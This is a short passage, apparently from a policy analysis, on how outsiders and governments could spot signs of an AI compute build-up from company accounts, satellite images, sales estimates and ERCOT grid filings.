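Outsiders could spot the first two signs from company accounts, satellite images and sales estimates, but false alarms would be common. For example, CoreWeave's accounts in late 2025 looked much like the start of a build-up, but the known cause was a delay at one developer. Outsiders could spot the fourth and fifth signs from grid filings in Texas, where ERCOT lists the sites due for each quarterly stability study, but they often couldn't do so elsewhere.

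The third sign is the most important and the hardest to see, because it depends on private contracts as well as on the number of stored chips. If the first two signs appeared at a company that supplies a leading lab, a government would have good reason to ask the company how many chips it was holding, who would use them and when it expected them to be in use.
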